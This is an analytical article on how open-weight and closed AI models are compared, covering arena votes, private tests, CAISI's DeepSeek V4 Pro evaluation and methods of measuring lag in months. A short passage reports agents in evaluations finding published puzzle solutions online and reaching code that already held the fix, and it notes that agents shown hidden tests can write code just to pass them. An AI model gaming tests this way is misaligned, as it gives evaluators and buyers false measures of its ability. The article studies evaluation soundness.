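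In the same week, K3 ranked ninth in text and tenth in the arena's broader coding ranking, according to IT之家. The coding score came from only 798 votes and had a margin of error of 22 points, so K3's rank could have been anywhere from second to below 27th. The result therefore neither confirmed nor contradicted K3's lead on websites.

K3 led in July because people preferred its web pages to those of the best American models, and it was then an excellent choice for designing websites. The result was weak evidence about programming in general, and weaker still about a national lead in AI. By the end of November, K3 had fallen to 23rd, 164 points behind Fable 5.2, which should win 72% of votes against it. An Alibaba model that entered the list in fourth place in September had fallen to 20th.

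Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3's success challenged the idea that Chinese laboratories advance mainly by distillation, and that they might "just be really good at developing models". He may be right, but arena votes can't show it, because distillation is quite good at copying the style of a stronger model's answers, which helps win votes.

### What an arena tie supports

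As with benchmark scores, a tie on an arena is informative only if the whole margin of error for the rating difference fits within a tolerance chosen beforehand. If the tolerance is 20 points, neither model should win more than about 53% of votes against the other.

A tie of this kind supports the claim that the arena's visitors like the two models' answers to their own requests about equally. This is useful to a company that wants a chatbot for everyday questions. Even with its current 44-point deficit in text, K3.1 Pro should win 44% of votes against the leader, so many users would be content with either. Price may not affect the choice, since K3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The company might still choose K3.1 Pro because it can run the weights itself.

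The tie does not show that the models are equally accurate or can do the same work. K3 and K3.1 Pro are tied in text but 25 points apart in front-end coding, well outside the margin of error. An overall tie can also occur when programmers mostly choose one model and people who want help with letters mostly choose the other. A buyer should therefore look at the ranking for the relevant kind of request, with style control on, and check that the rated version is the one on sale or available for download.

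## Testing on questions the developer has never seen

Arena visitors bring new questions every day, but they are poor judges of whether the answer to a difficult question is right. A held-out test combines new questions with a sound method of scoring the answers. Its questions are private or newer than the model, so the developer cannot have trained on them. This protection ends once developers can get the questions.

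### How private a private test can be

With an open model, a tester can download the weights, disconnect the computer from the internet and run a test that nobody else ever sees. With a closed model, the tester has to send the questions to a server run by the developer or a cloud company, and trust that nobody there keeps them. A test that compares an open model with a closed one is therefore semi-private at best, and the closed model's developer is the one that could see the questions.

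| Kind of test | Who can see the questions | How it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Fully private | Only the tester | The people who wrote the tasks sell similar ones as training data |
| Semi-private | The tester, a few partners, and companies whose services have run the test | Records of earlier runs end up in training data |
| Public but newer than the model | Everyone, from the day of publication | Later models train on it, or new questions closely resemble old ones |

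Even if the questions stay secret, a developer that learns the score of every version of a model can release the one with the luckiest score, unless the tester limits how many versions each developer may submit.

An agent with internet access may also find the answers during the test. CAISI read the records of its own evaluations and found that agents had solved some hacking puzzles by looking up published solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had let agents go online to install software, so they could also reach newer versions of the code that already contained the fix.

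### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI tested the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. According to CAISI, DeepSeek had reported that the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found its performance closer to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

| Field | Benchmark | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
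|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 32% (estimate) | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
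| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |

Only PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are held-out tests. In PortBench, which CAISI built, the model receives a working command-line program and must rewrite it in another programming language. The score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a published benchmark of the same kind, explains that the tests need to be hidden because an agent that can see them can write code to pass them without understanding the program. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, which may have shown the semi-private set to a few outside parties.

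CAISI committed itself to the list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which V4 Pro did well. It gave every model the same simple scaffold and the same budget in "weighted tokens". CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

The total counts a text again each time the model rereads it. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 different ones and processes 20 million in total uses 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 715,000 weighted tokens. The limit was 1 million on PortBench and the hacking test, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified.

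CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro itself, so the PortBench questions never reached DeepSeek's servers. In its July tests, CAISI used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, which meant sending the questions to outside servers. Nobody has shown that any questions leaked, but a leak would favor the closed models.

CAISI compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered comparable in both ability and price. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. The comparison did not include PortBench or ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.4 mini scored 41% on PortBench, about the same as V4 Pro.

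### Near-ties and wide gaps

V4 Pro scores one point below Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and slightly above it on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests. On hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, it trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points and GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39.

The PortBench gaps are too large to be due to chance, though their exact size is uncertain. CAISI's July report gives standard errors of 5.4 points for V4 Pro and 2.6 for GPT-5.5. Their scores differ by 34 points, with a margin of error of about 12. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 16 points. CAISI gives no standard error for Opus 4.6, but if it is near the 4.0 points for the later Opus 4.8, the margin of error is 13 points and the lead could be anywhere from 3 to 29 points.

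V4 Pro's near-ties in the table are all on single questions with short answers, while the wide gaps are on agent tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. Prior exposure to public tests does not fully explain this pattern, because V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. CAISI found a similar pattern in late 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, using only public benchmarks. That model scored 89.3% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, close to GPT-5's 89.8%, but 40.0% on the hacking test Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

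An evaluator could separate the effect of leaked questions from the effect of harder work by giving models two tests of the same skill, one public and one private. CAISI's suite comes closest with its two software benchmarks, where V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public one and 16 on the private one. Contamination or narrow tuning would produce this pattern. But the public benchmark involves repairing a fault and the private one involves rewriting a whole program, so the difference in tasks could also explain the wider gap.

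The same comparison raises a doubt about a closed model. Anthropic's SWE-Bench Verified score rose from 79% to 87% between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, while its PortBench score stayed at about 60%. PortBench's margin of error is large enough to hide a real gain of eight points, so the mismatch is only a reason to look further.

### Objections to the evaluation

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, point out that the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 account for the large gap in the overall rating. CAISI gives the five fields equal weight, and hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, so these three tests carry about half the weight. On the other six benchmarks, V4 Pro averages 0.7 points higher than Opus 4.6 and 4 points lower than GPT-5.5.

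Critics also fault CAISI for running V4 Pro on only part of the hacking test and estimating the rest, and for scoring ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. The estimate makes the hacking result less reliable. The scoring method matters less for the comparison, because CAISI used the same one for every model in its table.

Part of the answer is that most of the other six tests had little room to show a gap, since all three models score above 90% on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics contests. FrontierScience had plenty of room, and V4 Pro still came within 5 points of GPT-5.5. A fair reading is that V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 on short science and mathematics questions and was clearly weaker on the other work, a difference that the single figure of eight months does not show.

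Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI that its tasks are sound. Faulty tasks are a reasonable worry, since OpenAI found serious faults in many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined. CAISI promised a detailed description in May, but a description would not let outsiders check the tasks themselves. Results for a second open model offer some reassurance. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, and CAISI measured 41.7% for it on PortBench against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. A test with random faults would be unlikely to rank models so consistently, though a test that happened to suit American models would produce the same ranking.

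It also matters who runs the test. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promised to "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI" in the press release for CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and that the Intelligence Index shows a fairly constant gap between the US and China, while CAISI reports a widening one.

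Fixing the test suite in advance limits what a biased evaluator can do, but the evaluator can still choose a suite that favors its side. CAISI also published the results where V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6. Its chart contrasting its findings with DeepSeek's claims is less balanced, because the half covering CAISI's own tests shows only those where V4 Pro lags.

Other evaluators have found gaps too. UK AISI, a British government institute, and CAISI found K3 well below the best closed models at hacking in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, a non-government body, reaches a similar conclusion. Both reports support CAISI's finding on hacking, but neither covers PortBench.

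Brand and Lambert also object that a plain scaffold understates what models can do, because developers train their models in scaffolds such as Claude Code. Someone has ported Bun, a large programming tool, from the language Zig to Rust, with a million lines of changes, even though benchmarks with simpler scaffolds suggest that models cannot yet do this kind of work. Brand and Lambert want each model tested in the scaffold it works best in.

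That would give a better idea of each model's limits, but it would also make the scaffold part of the comparison. An equal set-up is unfair to open models only if they lose more from it than closed ones do, and nobody has measured this for V4 Pro. CAISI does adjust for individual models to some extent. In July it used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it scores were 5–10% lower. The two authors disagree about the result. Brand thinks open models are close to closed ones in real ability, while Lambert thinks closed ones are further ahead.

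### A private test on which an open model did well

Artificial Analysis also runs a private test, AA-Briefcase, and an open model came second on it. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 office tasks in four long projects. Specialists from companies such as Google and McKinsey spent months writing them. A model has to find what it needs among hundreds of files, including emails and chat messages that sometimes contradict each other, and then produce a spreadsheet, presentation or similar document.

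Each document gets three kinds of mark. The first comes from a rubric of facts and requirements, each of which the document either meets or doesn't. The other two come from comparing the document with another model's, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Artificial Analysis combines all three into one rating. Arena votes can reward polish over accuracy, but a polished document with the wrong figures fails the rubric. The test was far from saturated when it launched in June, as the top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

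Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3 in July:

| Model | Overall rating | Rubric checks passed | Presentation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1574 | 56% | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 1543 | 51% | 1471 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1501 | 41.8% | 1660 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1347 | Not given | 1492 |

K3's analysis was rated 1754, about the same as Fable 5's 1744. Its presentation was weaker than Sol's, so presentation does not explain its ranking. Kimi K2.6 had scored only 816, and a gain that large on private tasks is hard to explain by training on public benchmarks.

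K3 cost $10.57 per task, about ten times as much as K2.6 and more than Opus 4.8, though Fable 5 had cost over $31 in June. K3 also took 56 minutes on average, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. A buyer who needs the work quickly may prefer a faster model with a lower rating.

Artificial Analysis tested K3 through Moonshot's own service when the model's weights were not yet public. The instructions and files passed through the developer's servers, so the test is only semi-private for later Kimi models, including K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro scores 1672 on the current version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. That is level with Claude Fable 5.1 at 1669, since each rating has a margin of 8 to 10 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 1811. Closed developers' services have handled the same tasks, so any suspicion applies to them too.

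K3's success does not contradict CAISI's verdict on V4 Pro, a different model from an earlier month. GLM-5.2 gives a better comparison because it was run on both private tests. It scored 41.7% on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%, but on AA-Briefcase in June it ranked third and GPT-5.5 fourth. Both results may be right. Keeping questions secret guards against memorized answers, but each test still measures one kind of work, and an open model can be ahead on office documents while trailing badly on rewriting programs.

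### Fresh contests

People who cannot write their own questions can use newly published ones. Mathematics competitions publish new problems every year, and programming sites do so far more often. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis lists, keeps collecting problems from three programming contest sites, so a tester can score a model only on problems that appeared after its release.

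A contest used to compare two models has to be newer than both. CAISI's three mathematics contests date from 2024 and 2025, so V4 Pro and its rivals could all have trained on them. When CAISI checked its installation of GLM-5.2, it reproduced Z.ai's score on the 2026 AIME, but that contest took place in February and the model came out in June, so GLM-5.2 could have trained on it too.

DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, before that year's Stanford Math Tournament. R1 scored 75.0% when CAISI later tested it on 58 problems based on the tournament. Solving three quarters of a set of advanced school problems that it had not seen is good evidence of real ability. The score doesn't show whether R1 matched the closed models in the same table, GPT-5 and Opus 4, because they came out after the tournament.

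DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 scored 87.6% on the same problems. It also came out after the tournament, so leaked questions could have helped. But its score on SWE-Bench Verified rose too, from 25.4% to 44.6%, and a general improvement would explain both increases.

New school contests would no longer separate the best models very well. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both score at least 96% on all three of CAISI's contests. A single contest also has few problems. If two models score near 90% on 30 problems, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 15 percentage points. A tester needs harder problems or the combined results of several contests. Even then, a new problem may closely resemble one in the training data, because contest writers reuse ideas.

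Cloutier and colleagues took a looser approach, choosing mostly recent benchmarks to limit memorization. Recent benchmarks are a weaker safeguard than unseen questions, however, and they warn that developers can still train on close imitations of a public benchmark.

### Building a small private test

A company choosing between two models needs only a hundred tasks from its own work, not thousands of files, to see whether one model is much better at that work.

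1. Collect tasks that have never been online, such as finished jobs from the past few months. Remove anything confidential before sending them to an outside service.
2. Write a list of yes-or-no checks for each task. Have a colleague do a few of the tasks to find checks that reject good work.
3. Fix the tasks, tools, budget and number of attempts before running any model, and decide how large a difference would matter.
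4. Run the open model on your own machines or on a host you trust. Use a service for the closed model that promises not to keep or train on the data. Block internet access unless the job requires it.
5. Hide the models' names from whoever marks the work. If a language model does the marking, remember that its host also receives the checks.
6. Compare the models task by task. Suppose each of 100 tasks is a pass or a fail, model A alone passes 20 and model B alone passes 10. A leads by 10 points, but the margin of error is about 11. A test this size can detect a gap like the one between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on PortBench, but it cannot establish a tie to within three points.
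7. Keep some tasks back for the next generation of models. If a new model does much better on the old tasks than on equally hard unused ones, the old ones may have leaked.

Anyone publishing the result should let outsiders check as much as possible. Artificial Analysis released a complete fifth project, which does not count towards the scores, to show what the tasks and marking look like. A tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret question file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. When the questions are too old to be useful, the tester can release them, and readers can use the hash to confirm that they are the ones the models answered.

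## Measuring how many months behind a model is

The gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed model grew from three points to 12 in four days because the index was revised, although neither model had changed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index at its launch on 23 October 2026, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, after Artificial Analysis (2026) had released version 5 of the index with several new tests and new weights, the scores were 46 and 58.

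A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in index points, which means little to someone who doesn't know the tests behind the index. People can compare the lag with the time other work takes, such as securing a hospital's software or drafting an export rule. Before Kimi K3 came out, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios.

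Changes in the scale also affect a lag less than a gap in scores, because a lag depends on which model passed which, and when. It stays the same as long as the order of the models does. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 was about six points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index. By May 2026, after Epoch had recalculated the scores, the gap was less than three points, though their release dates had not changed. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated models' capability from 4,605 benchmark scores, then repeated the estimate without the benchmarks flagged for contamination. The ranking hardly changed (the correlation was 0.998), but the distances between models did.

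Models can still rank differently on different sets of tests, and there are several ways to decide when one model has caught up with another. Four recent measurements of the lag range from two to ten months.

### Timing each score separately

Ihle (2026) sets score thresholds on every benchmark, usually one at every 5%, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a threshold and the first open model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and reached several thresholds that no earlier model had reached. DeepSeek-R1 reached some of them on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later.

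Ihle collected about 110 such intervals from 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. In May 2026 the lag was 4–6 months on the public benchmarks and 8–10 months on the private ones.

The method works only if somebody has tested the relevant models. If a benchmark's owners never ran the best open model of 2025, the measured gap keeps growing until they test a later one. Ihle therefore rejected an interval whenever a missing model would probably have changed it much. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to accept more data. Many of the older scores, including most of those for MMLU and GSM8K, came from the models' own developers.

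When an open model makes a large jump, the average gap can overstate how far behind it is, because the jump closes long gaps as well as short ones. Suppose closed models reach 25% on a test in January and 50% in July, and an open model goes straight from 20% to 50% in October. It passes 25% nine months late and reaches 50% three months late, so the average gap is six months, although the model's current score is only three months behind. Something like this happened on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where Kimi K2.5 closed a gap of about ten months without being that far behind the frontier.

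### Epoch AI's index and its rule for a tie

Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks into one number per model, so it needs only one measure of lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better than the best open model available that day. The average lag was four months, and the average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

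"Significantly" matters here because every index score is an estimate. Epoch measures the uncertainty by resampling, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. Put all the benchmark scores in a pool, and draw as many scores as the pool contains, returning each one before the next draw. Some scores come up several times, and about 37% do not come up at all.
2. Fit the index to this altered set of scores, which gives every model a slightly different rating.
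3. Repeat this many times.
4. Compare the open model with an earlier closed model within each repetition. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of them, count it as having caught up.

The comparison has to take place within each repetition because the whole scale shifts a little between repetitions. Kimi K2.6's interval on the index was 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5's was 155 to 166. These overlap, but a repetition that raises K2.6's rating often raises GPT-5.5's too, so the difference between them is more certain than either rating.

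The 5% rule is generous to open models. If Epoch instead required the open model's estimated rating to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months. K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a rating of 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out on 18 November 2025. Under this stricter rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day it was released. Suppose it beat December's best closed model, GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), in 6% of the repetitions, but beat the frontier models of 5 February in fewer than 5%. Under the 5% rule, it would then have been two and a half months behind.

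This rule also favors models with fewer scores, because their wider uncertainty lets them "catch up" with more closed models. The six-month figure is better for judging a claim of parity because it does not reward missing data.

### CAISI's model of the odds

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It used the simplest form of item response theory, which comes from the study of school exams. The formula is like the one behind Epoch's index, but without the slope and for single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. If model *i* has ability θ and task *j* has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

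p = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The odds that model i succeeds on task j, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ_i − δ_j), where θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j is the task's difficulty. If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

CAISI then stretched the scale so that every 200 points multiply the odds by three. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 Pro has 800, so the difference is 460 points and the ratio is

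3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12

GPT-5.5 therefore has about 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. That does not make it 12 times as likely to succeed:

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

On easy tasks the same difference in ability almost disappears from the scores, as it does on a saturated benchmark.

To turn points into months, CAISI looked for the American model with about the same ability as V4 Pro. This was GPT-5, which was released eight and a half months earlier. CAISI also fitted straight lines to the abilities of the best American and Chinese models over time and found them roughly eight months apart. Strictly speaking, this is a gap between countries, but V4 Pro is open and the American leaders are closed.

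The statistical error is small. The American frontier rose from about 800 to 1260 in eight and a half months, or about 54 points a month, so CAISI's margin of 28 points for V4 Pro equals about two weeks of progress. But that margin covers only chance variation on the tests CAISI chose, not how the result might change with other tests.

### Counting back from the release of the weights

Raschka's method is the easiest to repeat. He starts from the day an open model's weights became public and looks back to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which the firm launched alongside version 5 of the Intelligence Index to keep models from different years on one scale.

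| Open model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

K3.1 Pro's score of 337 put it level with Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. No open model had scored higher by 3 December, so Raschka put the lag at 93 days, the time since Claude Fable 5.1's release.

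EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the model had reached the level of a closed American one "within 93 days". The model took 64 days, counting to the release of its weights, or 52 days, counting to 23 October, when Moonshot first offered it through its own service. The 93-day figure wrongly includes the 29 days that had passed since the weights came out.

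### Why the answers differ

The choice of tests makes the largest difference. Three measurements of DeepSeek V4 Pro start from nearly the same date and use similar rules, but their results differ by a factor of four. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the middle result, which comes from applying Raschka's kind of count to the Intelligence Index.

| Tests | Closed models at V4 Pro's level | Lag |
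|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| CAISI's selection | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

Private tests account for part of this. Ihle suspects that developers of open models filter test questions out of their training data less thoroughly, or train more for the tests, and Epoch gives this as one reason its four-month estimate may be too short. A single number also doesn't show which skills a model has. Interconnects considers the leading Chinese open models genuinely strong, but slightly more focused on benchmarks than their American rivals and very far behind on a few unusual tests.

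It is harder to tell how much of the extra lag comes from secrecy itself. All three of Ihle's reasoning benchmarks are private, so a longer lag on them could come from either the secrecy or the reasoning. The cause is also unclear on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, where K3.1 Pro fell much further behind. Private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, but the model's widest deficits were 31 points on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 29 on Terminal-Bench-Science, and Artificial Analysis describes neither as private. The open model Kimi K3 also did well on some private tests. It came second on AA-Briefcase and, according to Gradient's *Open vs closed model gap revisited*, third on an index of expert-written private tests from the firm Vals AI.

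The rule for ties can affect the measured lag as much as the tests do. Haselhorst, who timed open models on Epoch's index, also used it to compare two closed developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. On the May version of the index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.89 and OpenAI's older GPT-5 scored 150.00. If that counts as a tie, Anthropic took 109 days to match GPT-5; otherwise it took 182 days, until Opus 4.6. A difference of 0.11 points, which nobody would notice in use, therefore adds more than two months to the lag.

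The measured lag depends on the date, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. If a new open model arrives every 90 days and each is 60 days behind when it appears, the lag rises from 60 days to 150 and then drops back to 60. Measuring only on release days gives a lag of 60 days, while averaging over every day, as Epoch does, gives 105. Claims of parity tend to come just after a release, when the lag is shortest. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that every four to six months a new open model prompts claims that the gap has never been smaller.

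The gap also depends on which models count as open on that date. When Artificial Analysis published its new index on 27 October, K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available. Counting it as open puts the gap to the leader at 12 points, but the best open models that people could download then were 26 points behind.

All four methods look back. They measure how long ago closed models first reached the level of today's best open model. A company deciding whether to wait for an open model that matches today's best closed one needs the forward lag, the time until that happens. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro, and nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to reach that score.

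A forward count can also create a false trend. Suppose open models always match half of closed advances after three months and the other half after nine, for an average of six. Of the closed advances released six months ago, only the faster half would have been matched so far. A chart of matched advances would therefore show an average lag of three months for that group and six months for those released more than nine months ago, as if open developers had sped up. To avoid this, Ihle dated each interval by the open model's release. A backward count still leaves out every advance that no open model has matched, so it measures how long past gaps lasted but doesn't predict how long the remaining ones will last.

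**Unreleased models.** Every method starts its clock when a closed model becomes public, but the developer had the model before that. If both sides held their models back for equally long, this would not matter. Otherwise,

lag in ability = lag between releases + time the closed model was held back − time the open model was held back

Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable 5, assuming the Mythos model behind it was ready in mid-February. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 back for 60 days and Moonshot had held K3.1 Pro back for 20, the 64-day lag between releases would have meant a 104-day lag in ability. Buyers can ignore these delays because they can't buy an unreleased model. The delays matter more to a government that wants to know how far ahead its own country's laboratories are.

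### Errors that make the lag look longer

Some errors make open models look further behind than they are. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosts that promise not to store data, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Ihle, whose private benchmark uses such hosts, warns that these errors would lengthen the measured lag most on private tests. Part of the difference between 4–6 months and 8–10 months may therefore come from the hosts rather than the models.

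Closed models may also have had an advantage on some of the private tests. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, and closed developers' services have processed the semi-private ARC-AGI puzzles. If this raised their scores, the closed models reached some thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the measured lag for open models is too long.

Luck has a similar effect. On a test with a standard error of two points, a closed model whose true level is 48% has a 16% chance of clearing a 50% hurdle. If five such models take the test, the chance that at least one clears the hurdle is 58%. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so more closed models clear hurdles early by luck. Ihle did not correct for this.

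Late testing can also make open models appear further behind than they are. In October 2025, Epoch warned that its latest estimate of the gap was probably too large because newer open models, such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, did not yet have enough scores for a rating.

The sizes of these errors are unknown. Hosting faults and lucky crossings could plausibly reduce the private figure by a month or two, but their effect would have to be very large to reduce it to K3.1 Pro's 64 days.

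### The trend since 2023

The sources broadly agree about the early period. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and by Epoch's count no open model matched it until DeepSeek-V2, about 14 months later. Llama 3.1 405B was then level with the best closed model on Epoch's index from July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

They differ on what has happened since. Another estimate, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

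| Source | What it found | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average of 3.5 months from 2023 to October 2025, then 4 months in early 2026 | Roughly level |
| Cloutier and colleagues | 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, 4.8 to 6 months to match the first strong agents | Shrinking |
| yaroslavvb | 9.8 months in December 2024, about 2 to 3.5 months more recently | Shrinking |
| The Decoder, on the UK institute | 6–10 months in early 2025, later 4–7 | Shrinking |
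| Ihle | Shortest in January 2025, longer since | Growing |
| Raschka | 71, 130, 95 and 64 days for four leading releases | No steady trend |

The increase in Epoch's estimate from 3.5 months to four is too small to show that the gap grew. The earlier estimate had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates, from averaging over levels of performance to averaging over days.

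The estimates conflict most around the end of 2024. Yaroslavvb finds the widest gap at DeepSeek V3, released in December, while Ihle finds the narrowest around DeepSeek-R1, released in January. R1 was a big step forward, but the choice of index probably matters more. Yaroslavvb scored old models on the tests of 2026, which are so hard that models from 2023 and 2024 score close together near the bottom. V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus on those tests, though Opus was almost ten months old when V3 came out. On tests from its own period, V3 nearly matched GPT-4o. Yaroslavvb also had to exclude one small model, Solar Mini, because the index ranked it above clearly stronger models of the time. The steep fall from 9.8 months is therefore poor evidence of a trend, and so is Dborin's projection of a zero gap, which used the same index.

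Cloutier and colleagues avoid that problem by using different tests for each period, but their trend depends on when a period begins and which model begins it. They say the catch-up time halves with each generation. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, a little over half the 8.5 months in the previous period. But GPT-5.2 had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and an open model took six months to pass it. The 8.5-month period ends with R1's May 2025 update, whereas Ihle and Raschka count the original R1 as catching up with the same OpenAI model after 4.3 months. If the trend started from 4.3 months, the catch-up time would not have fallen.

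Ihle's finding that the lag is growing rests on more tests, but the data end in May 2026, before Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days is the shortest in Raschka's list, but it is only one release. The evidence supports a lag that has varied between about two and six months on mostly public tests since mid-2024, and a longer one on many private tests, but not a steady decline toward zero.

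Even if a lag stays the same in months, the difference in ability can grow. Mowshowitz guessed that K3 was six months behind and thought the lag had shortened, but added that "the months are denser now". Release schedules support this. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, the leading closed laboratories released a new model every 213 days on average in the first period, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. Similar lengths of time can also correspond to different gaps in ability. In Raschka's figures for 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 84 days and 14 Progress Index points ahead of Amazon's Ergo, but 93 days and 31 points behind the frontier.

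## Where equal scores hide a gap: long tasks and hacking

When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model was 64 days behind the frontier on overall scores, by Raschka's count. It was almost five months behind in simulated cyberattacks, where UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put it level with a closed model from June. An overall score can hide this gap because it combines short questions with tasks that take many steps.

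### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the model's chance of succeeding is *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 98% | 98% | 82% | 13% |

On single questions, these two models are one point apart. A test of 198 questions, the length of GPQA Diamond, would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points for that difference, so the two would probably look tied. But the first model is almost three times as likely as the second to finish a 100-step task. Its chance of success falls to 50% after 69 steps, and the second model's after 34. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can handle.

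Real agents can correct some of their mistakes. They run the code, see an error message and try again. If a model makes an error on a share *e* of its steps and repairs a share *c* of those errors, its chance of finishing becomes

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

A model that makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs half of its errors finishes a 100-step task 61% of the time. A model that makes errors on 2% of steps but repairs 80% of them finishes 67% of the time. The model that does worse on single questions can therefore do better on long tasks, and single-question tests can't show this because they give the model no chance to repair its errors.

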